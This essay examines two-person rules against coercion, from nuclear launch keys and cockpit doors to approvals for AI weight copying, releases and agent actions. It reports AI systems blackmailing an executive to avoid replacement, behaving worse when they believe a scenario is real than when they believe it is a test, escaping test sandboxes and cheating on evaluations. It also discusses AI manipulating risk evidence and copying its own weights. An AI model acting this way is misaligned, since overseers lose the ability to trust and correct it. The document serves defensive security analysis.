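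Unattended certified components are kept in a vault or storage container inside a no-lone zone. Each entrance needs either two padlocks that no one person can open alone or one lock that takes two combinations. Motion and door detectors report to a remote post that is always staffed. Kidnapping one key holder wouldn't be enough to get in, and a gang that brought both key holders would still have to deal with the alarm.

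### Launch keys and cryptographic keys

Most two-person rules depend on each person paying attention, but a designer can sometimes build the rule into the equipment. According to the journalist Eric Schlosser, quoted in Wellerstein's *Two-man rule* (2018), the Titan II, an early US nuclear missile, would launch only if two officers turned their keys at the same time. The switches were too far apart for one person to reach both, so an officer who stole his partner's key still couldn't launch the missile alone.

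Distance between the switches doesn't help if one officer forces the other to turn a key. In the later Minuteman system, other launch centres can inhibit a launch that one crew has started, which gives some protection even when both officers in a centre have given in to coercion.

Cryptographic keys need a slightly different rule, because a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place. John Walker, a communications specialist in the US Navy, sold key material to the Soviet Union for years before his arrest in 1985. *Two-Person Integrity*, a military training text, describes the safeguards:

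- Two authorized people are present whenever anyone handles the material.
- The container has two combination locks.
- The equipment that uses the keys has two locking devices and a physical barrier.

Nobody may hold both combinations or both keys. A separate U.S. Air Force instruction applies the same policy to all Top Secret keys and the equipment that generates them. The locks matter because either person might come back alone after both have left.

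### What a second person does against coercion

Suppose a blackmailer threatens a technician's family and orders him to copy a secret key at work. If he is never alone with the key, he has to copy it without his partner noticing or persuade her to help. He can truthfully tell the blackmailer this, and the blackmailer can check the published rule. His partner may also notice that he is frightened, and he can tell her about the threat in person instead of using a phone the blackmailer might be monitoring.

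A second person does much less against armed intruders, who can point a gun at both. In the earlier payoff table, a second key holder made the gang's attempt much less profitable, but only because it had to coerce them separately. If they sit in the same room, the gang needs one team and one visit. Suppose the first holder gives in 80% of the time and the second then gives in 95% of the time. The gang's chance of success is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, and with the original costs and risk of capture it expects to gain

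0.76 × $1,000,000 − 0.10 × $2,000,000 − $50,000 = $510,000

That is only $40,000 less than it would expect from threatening one person. The intruders may even find two people easier to coerce, because they can hurt one to make the other comply.

One partner can also coerce the other, even without a weapon. A senior officer who tells a junior one to look away has power over her career. The Air Force requires both of them to stop a wrong act, but the junior officer still has to decide whether to oppose the person who writes her appraisal. Pairing people from different chains of command would make it easier for her to object.

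A two-person rule makes bribery harder, because the person who is bribed has to recruit a colleague, who may report him. Someone acting under threat can also try to recruit a colleague, who may be more willing to help a person whose child is in danger than one who has taken a bribe.

A pair is therefore best protected when someone outside the room can see or hear them and doesn't have to obey them, as with the remote alarm post at an Air Force storage site. A duress signal from either person would also help if the people receiving it took it seriously, which SOE failed to do when Lauwers left out his security check.

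### Missile crews who broke the rules

Two officers staff a Minuteman launch centre for 24-hour shifts, and one may sleep while the other stays awake. They must keep the blast door closed while one sleeps, so that an intruder can't reach the launch codes when only one officer is alert. In October 2013 the Associated Press reported that the Air Force had twice that year caught crews leaving the door open while an officer slept. Officials told the agency that it had happened many more times undetected.

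Having several people present doesn't help if all of them are asleep. In July 2008, three officers at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota fell asleep while responsible for a device containing launch codes. The lapse probably caused no danger, because the Air Force had already replaced the codes and the device was in a locked container.

A 2014 cheating scandal is more worrying for rules that depend on partners reporting each other. The Air Force found that launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had shared answers to monthly proficiency tests, or had known about it and kept quiet. The investigation involved about half of the base's launch officers. They all faced the same pressure to get perfect scores, and anyone who reported a colleague would have exposed friends and perhaps himself.

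None of these cases involved a coercer, but they suggest how one might succeed. He could wait for a crew that had stopped following the rule, or threaten to expose an officer who had broken it.

### The NSA's two-person rule after Snowden

Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked secret documents about its surveillance programs in 2013. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) reports that a contractor in Hawaii took about 1.5 million documents between August 2012 and May 2013. Keith Alexander, the agency's director, responded to the leak with a two-person rule, according to Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018).

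The rule was one of 40 new security measures. In June 2015 the NSA told two congressional committees that it had completed 34 of them. The inspector general's auditors then examined seven of the 40, including two-person access to data centres and machine rooms, at four sites they hadn't chosen at random.

The Department of Defense Inspector General's auditors found that the agency had only partly introduced two-person access. It followed a consistent process for authorizing entry, but the auditors found unlocked server racks and other sensitive equipment at NSA Texas, the Utah Data Center and a laboratory at North Carolina State University, three of the four sites. The agency also had no guidance on managing the keys. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) calls the published report heavily redacted, and the redactions hide much of what the auditors saw inside the rooms.

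Unlocked racks undermine a two-person rule in a large data centre, where two people can enter together and then work in different rows, out of each other's sight. By the Air Force's standard, each would have had an opportunity to tamper, and they would have to report a violation. Locking the racks and dividing control of the keys would reduce the area each person has to watch.

The auditors also found that the NSA hadn't effectively reduced the number of people with special system privileges, or the number allowed to move data on removable media. Both groups matter more than the people who can enter a machine room, since an administrator may be able to copy files from his desk. A two-person rule at the door wouldn't stop him. A second person would also have to approve what he did on the computer.

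The auditors blamed the lack of a strategy for introducing the measures and judging when they were complete. In 2018 Nextgov reported that the NSA's own inspector general still listed two-person access among the significant recommendations the agency hadn't properly carried out. NSA (2018) replied that management agreed with all the recommendations and was committed to implementing them. Burgess, a former CIA officer, found the same shortcoming in a later inspector general's report, which mentions a review due to start by 30 December 2021.

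The agency had a large budget, a recent disaster and attention from Congress, yet it hadn't fully introduced its rule after five years, and apparently still hadn't after eight. None of these audits tested whether the rule worked where staff followed it.

### Two people in the cockpit

On 24 March 2015 the captain of Germanwings flight 9525 left the cockpit. The co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked him out and flew the aircraft into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. French investigators found that Lubitz had briefly selected an altitude of 100 feet on the previous flight that day, also while the captain was out of the cockpit, without anyone noticing.

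Airlines had strengthened cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001. On this type of aircraft, crew outside can enter an emergency code, which opens the door after a short delay unless someone inside refuses. The option to refuse protects against a hijacker who has forced a cabin attendant to give up the code. This cancellable delay works well as long as the person inside is trustworthy. In this case, the only dangerous person on the aircraft was inside and could keep everyone else out.

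Three days after the crash, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency recommended that airlines keep at least two authorized people in the cockpit at all times, including at least one qualified pilot. When a pilot went to the lavatory, a cabin attendant would normally take the empty place. US airlines already did this.

In 2016 the agency relaxed its advice and let airlines decide after assessing their own risks. German airlines, including Germanwings and its parent Lufthansa, announced in April 2017 that they would drop the rule. They argued that it hadn't made flights safer and might have made them less safe, because the cockpit door was open more often and for longer as cabin crew went in and out, which gave a hijacker more chances to get in.

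A cabin attendant in the cockpit wouldn't satisfy the Air Force rule, because she probably couldn't tell whether a pilot had entered a dangerous setting. She might still help by letting the captain back in or alerting the rest of the crew, unless the pilot stopped her. It's hard to measure whether that benefit outweighs the risk of the extra door openings. Hijackings and deliberate crashes by pilots are so rare that no airline could get a meaningful answer by comparing crash rates with and without the rule.

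### Whether a second nurse catches mistakes

Hospitals provide better data, because nurses give medicines millions of times and make enough mistakes for researchers to count. Many hospitals require a second nurse to check high-risk medicines before the first one gives them. The errors are accidental, so the results apply more directly to how well a second person notices mistakes than to how well the rule works against threats.

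In their review *Double checking the administration of medicines* (2012), Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara found only one randomized trial in a real hospital. It compared one nurse with two. With two nurses, errors fell 29%, from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 medicines given, so a second nurse had to check about 1,160 medicines to prevent one error. Alsulami and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to justify double-checking in general.

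A later review by Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020), *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, covered 13 studies and reached a similar conclusion. Only three were good quality. One of those found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no association, and the third measured only how often nurses carried out the check. Nurses did the check between 52% and 97% of the time in the studies that reported it. No study measured whether patients suffered less harm.

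Koyama and colleagues also found that few studies distinguished independent checks from "primed" ones. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose without knowing the first nurse's answer, whereas in a primed check she hears that answer before confirming it. A nurse who is asked "five millilitres, is that right?" is more likely to see five millilitres.

In a study published in 2021, Westbrook, Li and colleagues watched nurses give more than 5,000 medicines in an Australian children's hospital. Almost all the compulsory double-checks were primed rather than independent, and medicines that received one had no fewer errors than those that didn't. The study was observational, so differences between medicines might have hidden a benefit. It still suggests that hospitals had introduced the less demanding primed checks and expected the results of independent ones.

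These studies show that a second signature is weak evidence that a second person checked independently, though they don't prove that second checkers are useless. Bybit's three signatures had the same weakness, since each signer confirmed what the website had already shown them.

### Sagan's argument that extra people can reduce safety

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford who studies nuclear accidents, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards at a nuclear site can make it less secure. The usual argument for more guards is that if each independently misses an intruder 10% of the time, two both miss him 1% of the time and all three miss him 0.1% of the time. Sagan disputes the assumptions behind this calculation.

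One of his objections is that people shirk when they think somebody else is watching. Suppose a guard who knows he is working alone catches 90% of wrong acts. Two guards who each make less effort because of the other are still better than one if each catches more than 68%. Below that, the pair misses more than 10% of wrong acts, and the site would be safer with one guard.

A two-person rule can also fail when one cause affects everyone. Two guards who have learned the same wrong procedure will both approve it. Adding guards can also cause a failure, since each new person with access might be corrupt or under threat. If each guard has a 1% chance of being corrupt, a site with 20 guards has an 18% chance of employing at least one corrupt guard, which matters if one is enough to let a thief in.

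Sagan's last objection is that people take more risks when they feel better protected. Managers who trust the guards may store more material on the site or let other safeguards lapse. The unlocked racks at the NSA could be an example if staff thought the control on the door made the locks unnecessary. The auditors don't give that explanation in their published findings.

A two-person rule partly answers the objection about corrupt insiders, because one corrupt person still has to get past a partner. With 20 guards and the same 1% chance each, the site has only a 1.7% chance of employing two or more corrupt guards. If it employs two, drawing the pairs at random would put them together about once in 19 shifts. They would eventually be paired, but drawing the pairs shortly before each shift would keep them from planning for it.

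Defenders of redundancy can also reply that designers can create independence. The second nurse can calculate the dose before hearing the first nurse's answer. Partners can come from different units, with different training and managers. Each can have their own source of information and their own way to raise the alarm. These measures take time and money, which may explain why hospitals so often settle for a primed check.

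Managers can test whether two checkers are independent by planting harmless errors, much as airports insert images of fictitious weapons into the X-ray pictures that screeners see. Suppose a hospital plants 200 errors and each checker alone misses 10% of them. If the checkers are independent, about two errors should get past both. If ten do, something is affecting both checkers, and adding a third with the same habits would achieve little.

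To test a two-person rule, the tester could have one member of the pair attempt a harmless wrong step and see whether the other stops it. The senior partner should sometimes play that role, since a junior partner may catch every mistake except her supervisor's. The junior partner also needs to know that stopping a superior won't harm her career. Otherwise she may keep quiet, and the test won't show whether she noticed the mistake. No safe test can reproduce the pressure of a real gun or a threat to someone's child, so even a pair that passes may give in under a real threat.

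## Who approves high-consequence AI actions and how they can be pressured

A high-consequence AI action is one taken by an AI system, or concerning one, that is hard to reverse and could do great harm. Someone at the lab that built the system or at an organization that uses it usually has to approve the action, and a coercer can threaten that person just as he could threaten a cashier. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have published parts of their rules.

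### How long each approval can wait

A release can wait for a committee to meet, but an AI agent, which carries out tasks by itself, may need an answer within seconds. The waiting times in the table are rough estimates.

| Approval | How long it can usually wait | Whether the organization can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | Days or weeks | It can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one that people have downloaded |
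| Starting or resuming a large training run | Hours or days | It can stop the run, but loses the money it has spent |
| Copying model weights | Hours, if someone planned the copy | Not once a copy has left its control |
| Giving an agent new access | Minutes or hours | It can withdraw the access, but may not be able to repair what the agent did with it |
| Approving one step of a running agent | Seconds or minutes | It can restore a deleted file from a backup, but can't recall an email |

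Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the laboratory's safeguards, so copying the weights is the hardest of these acts to reverse.

### Releasing a model

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each left the final decision on a release to very few people. Anthropic's policy gave it to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversaw the policy. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal safety group advised, the chief executive or someone he designated decided, and the board could reverse the decision. A coercer who wanted a release had only one or two people to pressure, although many colleagues would probably notice a launch that skipped the usual tests.

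Anthropic has since added outside checks on the evidence behind its decisions. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since 8 July, commits the company to publishing risk reports that weigh the dangers of its models against their benefits. Once its models can dramatically speed up AI research, the company plans to have at least one disinterested outside party review those reports.

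According to Anthropic (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power in April to request these reviews and to approve or reject the reviewers the company selects. The Trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and chooses some of its directors. Executives therefore can't pick a friendly reviewer by themselves, though reviewing a report is a weaker power than voting on a release.

### Starting or resuming a training run

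According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't have adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It says it can still pause whenever it sees fit.

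An executive who can choose whether to pause may be easier to pressure than one who must pause under a rule. The rule lets him tell an impatient investor or official that the decision isn't his, much as a cashier can point to a time lock.

The old rule gave him only a limited excuse, because Anthropic had written it and could rewrite it. The company issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Schelling's buyer had the same problem, because the third party to his bet could cancel it.

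Outside evaluators are due to examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. They will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed. The published arrangements don't require the evaluators' consent for the run.

### Copying model weights

Anthropic uses a two-person rule for weights. Anthropic lists "two-party authorization for model weight access" among more than 100 security controls that protect its more capable models. In a non-binding plan from October 2024, the company described the procedure it intended to use:

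1. An employee who needs the weights gives a reason and confirms the request with a hardware device.
2. Another employee approves the request.
3. The first employee receives temporary access, with only the permissions the task requires.

The plan doesn't require the two employees to have different managers, sit in the same room or speak to each other. An employee who approves a request from another building is more like a distant key holder than like an Air Force technician, who has to watch the whole task. Anthropic says it withheld sensitive security details, so it may have stricter unpublished rules.

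The company also limits how much data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Weights are very large files, so a limit that hardly affects ordinary work can make copying them slow. A thief copying a hypothetical one-terabyte file would need about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, but about nine days at 10 megabits a second.

The limit therefore still delays a coercer who has obtained both approvals. It helps only if somebody notices the transfer and can stop it, and it does not stop a thief from carrying the data out on a disk. Anthropic called its first version of these limits preliminary.

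RAND, a US research organization, advises laboratories to reduce the number of people who can access model weights, watch for insider threats and hire outsiders to imitate attackers. In a separate list of controls, it recommends encrypting the weights and restricting access by role. Having fewer people with access gives a coercer fewer targets but makes each one easier to identify. The coercer still needs to force only one of them if any of them can use the weights alone.

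### Giving an agent access and approving its steps

An approval rule can't control access that an agent gets without asking, and agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic have gotten access that nobody meant to give them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed, then entered outside organizations' systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

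For agents with extensive access to sensitive systems, Anthropic recommends dividing up internal systems, reviewing code and monitoring what the agents do. It also plans to log every critical activity in its own AI development and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems. Logs can show afterwards that an agent should not have been given access, which may be soon enough if the agent hasn't yet done anything irreversible.

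The person running an AI agent is usually the one who approves its individual steps. If the agent asks for approval 300 times in a working day and each request takes a minute to check properly, the checks take five hours, and a second person would need another five. Few organizations would pay for that, so the person running the agent will probably approve most requests at a glance or approve whole categories of steps in advance.

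### Outside evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that the evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and could follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys its models. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar pledge.

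On 29 September executives of both companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, along with executives of Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

By late November the two laboratories had made these arrangements:

| Laboratory | Evaluator | Work | Terms |
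|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Assessing risks across the company | Six staff with employee-like access, who can publish without approval |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Narrower access, and needs approval to publish |
| Anthropic | Faculty, part of Accenture | Testing models and safeguards | Early stage, with more limited access than METR |
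| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Checking whether models could secretly work against their developers | Six staff for four months |
| OpenAI | METR | Looking for misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Reviewing OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks from early December |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analysing the inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

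The laboratories and evaluators argued over who would control the findings. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

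Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a nonprofit, had begun to receive employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. Customer data, legally privileged documents and the design of the models remain off limits.

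OpenAI announced its four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One of them, Transluce, said in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides on its requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full report.

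Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI says it expects to deepen the relationships, and Transluce plans to return for a fuller assessment in early 2027.

Money could also weaken an evaluator's independence. Anthropic will fund Accenture's evaluation work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot.

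Transluce's terms don't let it stop a release or a training run. According to Reuters, METR's rights at Anthropic cover what it can see and publish. Someone trying to force an approval doesn't have to coerce either organization, although their involvement raises the risk that someone will discover the coercion and report it.

### Criminals

A criminal might steal a model's weights to sell them or demand a ransom. Anthropic designed its weight protections mainly against sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state, which would include organized criminals. Its October 2024 plan also covered physical security, with sweeps for listening devices, searches for intruders and simulated break-ins. These measures protect the company's premises, but a kidnapper can still target an employee at home.

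Stolen model weights would hold their value better than the Manhattan Savings Institution's registered bonds, because nobody can cancel a copied model. In the payoff model, *V* falls only as newer AI models overtake the stolen one.

There is no well-documented case of a coercer physically forcing someone at an AI laboratory to approve an AI action, comparable to the attack on Whittelsey, the Northampton cashier. That is weak evidence of safety, because a victim might keep quiet, as many cryptocurrency owners do, and the laboratory might not want to reveal which employees can approve what.

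### Governments

A government can keep up a threat for months, perhaps by targeting an employee's relatives abroad. In May 2025 Anthropic amended its policy to exclude "sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders" from the attackers its security standard had to withstand. An employee who approves copying the model weights because a foreign government has threatened his family would seem to belong in the second group. The standard therefore didn't cover one of the most capable coercers, though two-party authorization would still make it harder for a government to obtain the weights this way.

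In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic sets a higher aim for developers of AI that can automate the work of large research teams. It recommends that they make a strong case that even groups backed by leading states couldn't use stolen weights to cause a catastrophe. It expects this to require roughly the fourth of RAND's five security levels. But it says it can't commit to following these recommendations unless other developers do the same. By April 2026, Anthropic had launched research projects on unconventional defences against the best-resourced attackers.

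A government may not need an approval. The attacks RAND considered range from simple deception to a military takeover of the laboratory. Soldiers who seize the computers are using what Schelling called brute force, and rules about who may approve a copy won't stop them.

### A superior within the organization

A manager can threaten an approver's career without breaking into anything, and he can do it during an ordinary meeting. He can also ask someone else. Suppose five employees can each approve a request, and each would refuse an improper one 80% of the time. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one agrees is

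1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

or 67%. If the request needs two approvals, the chance falls to about 26%. These figures are invented, and employees who all depend on the same manager for promotion won't decide independently.

Anthropic recommends that laboratories with AI capable of automating research restrict or monitor even the chief executive and the technical staff with the most access, so that none of them can bypass the rules on using the models. The success of these controls would depend on whether the people operating them could refuse the chief executive's orders and keep their jobs.

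Employees also need someone to whom they can report concerns. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let staff report violations anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. In March 2026 the company published a revised policy against retaliation, with more ways to report a concern and a way to ask questions informally.

At OpenAI, a dispute over three dismissals may have made staff more cautious. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the company dismissed them for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, colleagues who believe Balesni's have a reason to keep concerns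 to themselves.

The terms of OpenAI's pilot programme also limit private conversations. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve the company before discussing anything of substance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to more employees. That may work for a technical question, but an approver under pressure from his own manager is unlikely to use a channel that alerts the company first.

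An approver could feel forced to agree, even without a threat from above, in a company whose culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleges that it has such a culture, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet tested these claims.

### AI systems that threaten people

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether an AI system might itself use threats. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's researchers placed 16 leading models in simulated companies, where each could read email and act without supervision. In one scenario, the model discovered that an executive was having an affair and that the company planned to replace the model with another AI system. The researchers measured how often the model tried to blackmail the executive to avoid being replaced.

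Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 96% of runs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95%, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek R1 in 79%, according to iAfrica. The researchers left OpenAI's o3 out of the main results because it misunderstood the scenario. In an adjusted version, o3 used blackmail 9% of the time.

These rates don't predict how often a model would blackmail someone at work. The researchers deliberately limited the model's options to failure or harm, and Fortune (2025) quotes their caution that real deployments usually offer better alternatives. The people and companies were fictional, and Anthropic said it had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real use.

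However, Claude misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test. A model that recognizes a test may therefore look safer than it would be in actual use.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes later frontier models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers while acting as autonomous agents. These case studies cover different behaviour from the 2025 blackmail scenario, so they can't show whether newer models are less likely to make threats.

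An AI system that can influence what an approver reads might not need to threaten him. Anthropic warns that AI may come to do much of the research behind risk assessments while being capable of manipulating the evidence. An executive who approves a release based on such an assessment would be in the same position as Bybit's signers, who approved what a falsified screen showed them.

People can also use AI systems to apply pressure, and sending threats by computer costs little. Suppose a coercer uses an agent to threaten 200 approvers, each with a 1% chance of giving in. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one gives in is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. A kidnapper could not target that many people. Arrest might deter the person who runs the agent, but if an agent acts on its own, only cutting off its access will stop it.

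An agent can also pretend to be several people. It might use five false identities to press a software maintainer, who decides which changes go into a shared program, to accept a harmful change. A maintainer who treats each identity as a separate person may think five people independently support the request.

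## How each device would work for AI approvals

Researchers and security engineers have begun adapting split authority, two-person presence and waiting periods to AI. Most of their designs are drafts or prototypes, and they apply to model weights, the chips that run models, or the actions of agents.

### Published proposals for weights and chips

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft set of rules for protecting model weights against an attack comparable to one by 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Two authorized people would have to approve sensitive operations on a protected model. If the operation involved weights, at least one of them would need the laboratory's highest internal clearance. Two people would also have to be present at all times in the rooms that house the protected systems. Computers with direct access to the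 weights would run only tested and signed code, and a physical limit on outgoing data would force large transfers onto encrypted disks.

The task force behind the draft wants laboratories to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. It leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. Vetting protects less against coercion than against disloyalty, because someone can still threaten the child of a loyal employee who passes every check.

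The company OPAQUE has released a standard for AI weights that a laboratory sends to a customer's computers. The weights stay encrypted until the hardware proves that it meets conditions the laboratory has signed, according to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026). The check can't distinguish an authorized key from one an attacker has already extracted from the hardware. The public demonstration uses synthetic evidence.

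Other proposals would build these controls into the chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a tamper-resistant processor that enforces rules about how an AI chip may run. It would accept a new rule only if enough designated parties had authorized it. It would also keep accurate time, so in principle it could work like a vault's time lock. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with this processor would displace older ones 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes chips that run a job only with a verifier's signature, and estimates that they are two to five years away.

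### Published proposals for agents

*AuthGuard-R* (2026) applies a threshold scheme to robots controlled by language models. Before a high-risk action, *t* of *n* authorities must sign a message that covers the mission, the exact action, a summary of the robot's state, an expiry time and a counter. Nobody can reuse an old approval, because the details no longer match. The security proof assumes that the attacker controls fewer than *t* signers, so the scheme offers no protection against a coercer who forces *t* people to sign.

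Two other designs produce better records of who approved what. *HDP* (2026) keeps a signed record of what a person authorized an agent to do, but doesn't enforce it. People currently have to authorize one after another, but a planned version would let several sign at once. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) covers agents that have halted, and can require signatures from several named people, counting each person only once. A signer can still approve something malicious, but can't later deny having approved it.

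*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes something close to a cancellable delay. When agents from two organizations make a deal, both state the terms in a structured form. A clearance period then gives the people responsible for the agents time to intervene before the deal takes effect.

### An illustrative design for releasing weights

The following example combines these devices, and its numbers are invented. A laboratory wants to publish a model's weights for anyone to download, a step it can't undo. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that once other organizations hold the weights, safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable", according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026).

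The laboratory has five approvers: two in San Francisco, two in London and one in Toronto. A release takes five steps:

1. The laboratory names the exact file and where it will publish it.
2. Three of the five approve, each using a hardware key and a personal code.
3. A release machine checks the approvals, alerts all five approvers and an outside body, and starts a 72-hour clock.
4. Any approver can cancel before the clock runs out, and so can the outside body.
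5. If nobody cancels, the machine decrypts and publishes that file and no other.

Each approver also has a duress code, which looks like the ordinary code to everyone except the outside body.

The approvals cover a digital fingerprint of the file, because a coercer could otherwise swap in an altered file after the vote. The change could be tiny. Help Net Security describes an experiment in which researchers planted a lasting backdoor in a model by changing about 0.02% of its parameters.

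### A gunman

Suppose a gunman breaks into the Toronto approver's home and makes her approve a release. She enters her duress code. He now has one approval out of three. Taking over the London office instead would get him only two. The outside body has three days to call the police and stop the release.

A larger gang could seize three approvers in two cities, but the other two would receive an alert about an unplanned release. To prevent any of the five from cancelling it, the gang would have to hold them all for 72 hours. If each kidnapping carried a 10% chance of capture at the start and another 1% each hour, the gang would avoid capture in all five only about 1.6% of the time. It would also still have to deal with the outside body.

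The gunman is more likely to succeed when a genuine release is one signature short. If two approvers have signed and two have no strong view, he only needs to force the fifth to sign. The others have little reason to cancel, so the duress signal is the only warning.

The design doesn't protect an approver if a gunman thinks the 72-hour wait is a bluff and hurts her to get the weights sooner. Publishing the rules would make the wait more believable, but it would also give him a reason to look for an engineer who can copy the weights without using the release machine.

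### A blackmailer with weeks to spend

A blackmailer can threaten all five approvers' families by message and order them not to cancel. The 72-hour wait makes this hardly any harder for him, but he still needs all five to obey and tell nobody. If each independently has a 30% chance of doing so, the chance that all five do is only 0.24%. One threat that frightens everyone equally, such as proof that he has already hurt someone, would make their decisions much less independent.

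More time also helps a coerced approver. One who has three weeks can visit the outside body in person, whereas one held at gunpoint can only enter a code.

A blackmailer may do better to target a researcher than an approver. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines how attackers could steal the techniques behind AI models. Participants in the study rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for attackers at every level of capability. Unlike model weights, these techniques exist in documents, conversations and people's heads, so a blackmailed researcher could explain one over the phone without a quorum's approval. The techniques are also valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

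### A chief executive or a government

A chief executive who can replace the approvers doesn't need to threaten them. He could appoint three loyal ones and publish the weights three days later. The design therefore needs a rule that changing the list of approvers takes longer than a release, perhaps 30 days, and requires the outside body's consent. It would also help if he employed no more than two of the five approvers.

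He could try to change the rules instead. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that over the past two years all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their safety promises, with no outside standard to stop them. The release rules would be harder to change if they were written into a contract with the outside body or into law.

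Staff provide some protection when they refuse an improper order, but an executive might get an AI system to do the work instead. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* recommends that developers make AI research systems refuse to help anyone get around security.

A government can't get a quorum by pressuring only the people within its borders, because no country in the example has three approvers. But a government is still harder to resist, because it can seize the release machine or order an outside body in its territory to ignore a signal. Putting that body abroad would help against one government but give another more influence over the release.

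A government that wants to prevent a release has a much easier task, because it needs only one cancellation. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the US government in effect limited Anthropic's deployment of its Mythos-class models in June 2026 and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. The illustrative design would not have resisted those decisions, whatever their merits.

### An AI system that can read internal messages

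If the model under review can read the approvers' email, it can find out who supports the release, who is on holiday and who has something to hide, much as the models in Anthropic's blackmail experiments did. It still can't use the approvers' hardware keys, so it needs three people to approve the release. But it might read or block a duress alert sent over the laboratory's network.

If the AI prepared the test results, it could get three honest approvals without threatening anyone. Nobody would send a duress signal, and nobody would cancel unless they had another source of information.

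It could also copy the weights without asking. Thiergart and colleagues treat models that try to copy themselves as a kind of insider threat. They expect many of their defences against governments to work against such models too, but their first draft includes none designed specifically for that threat.

### Delays for rare decisions and for agent steps

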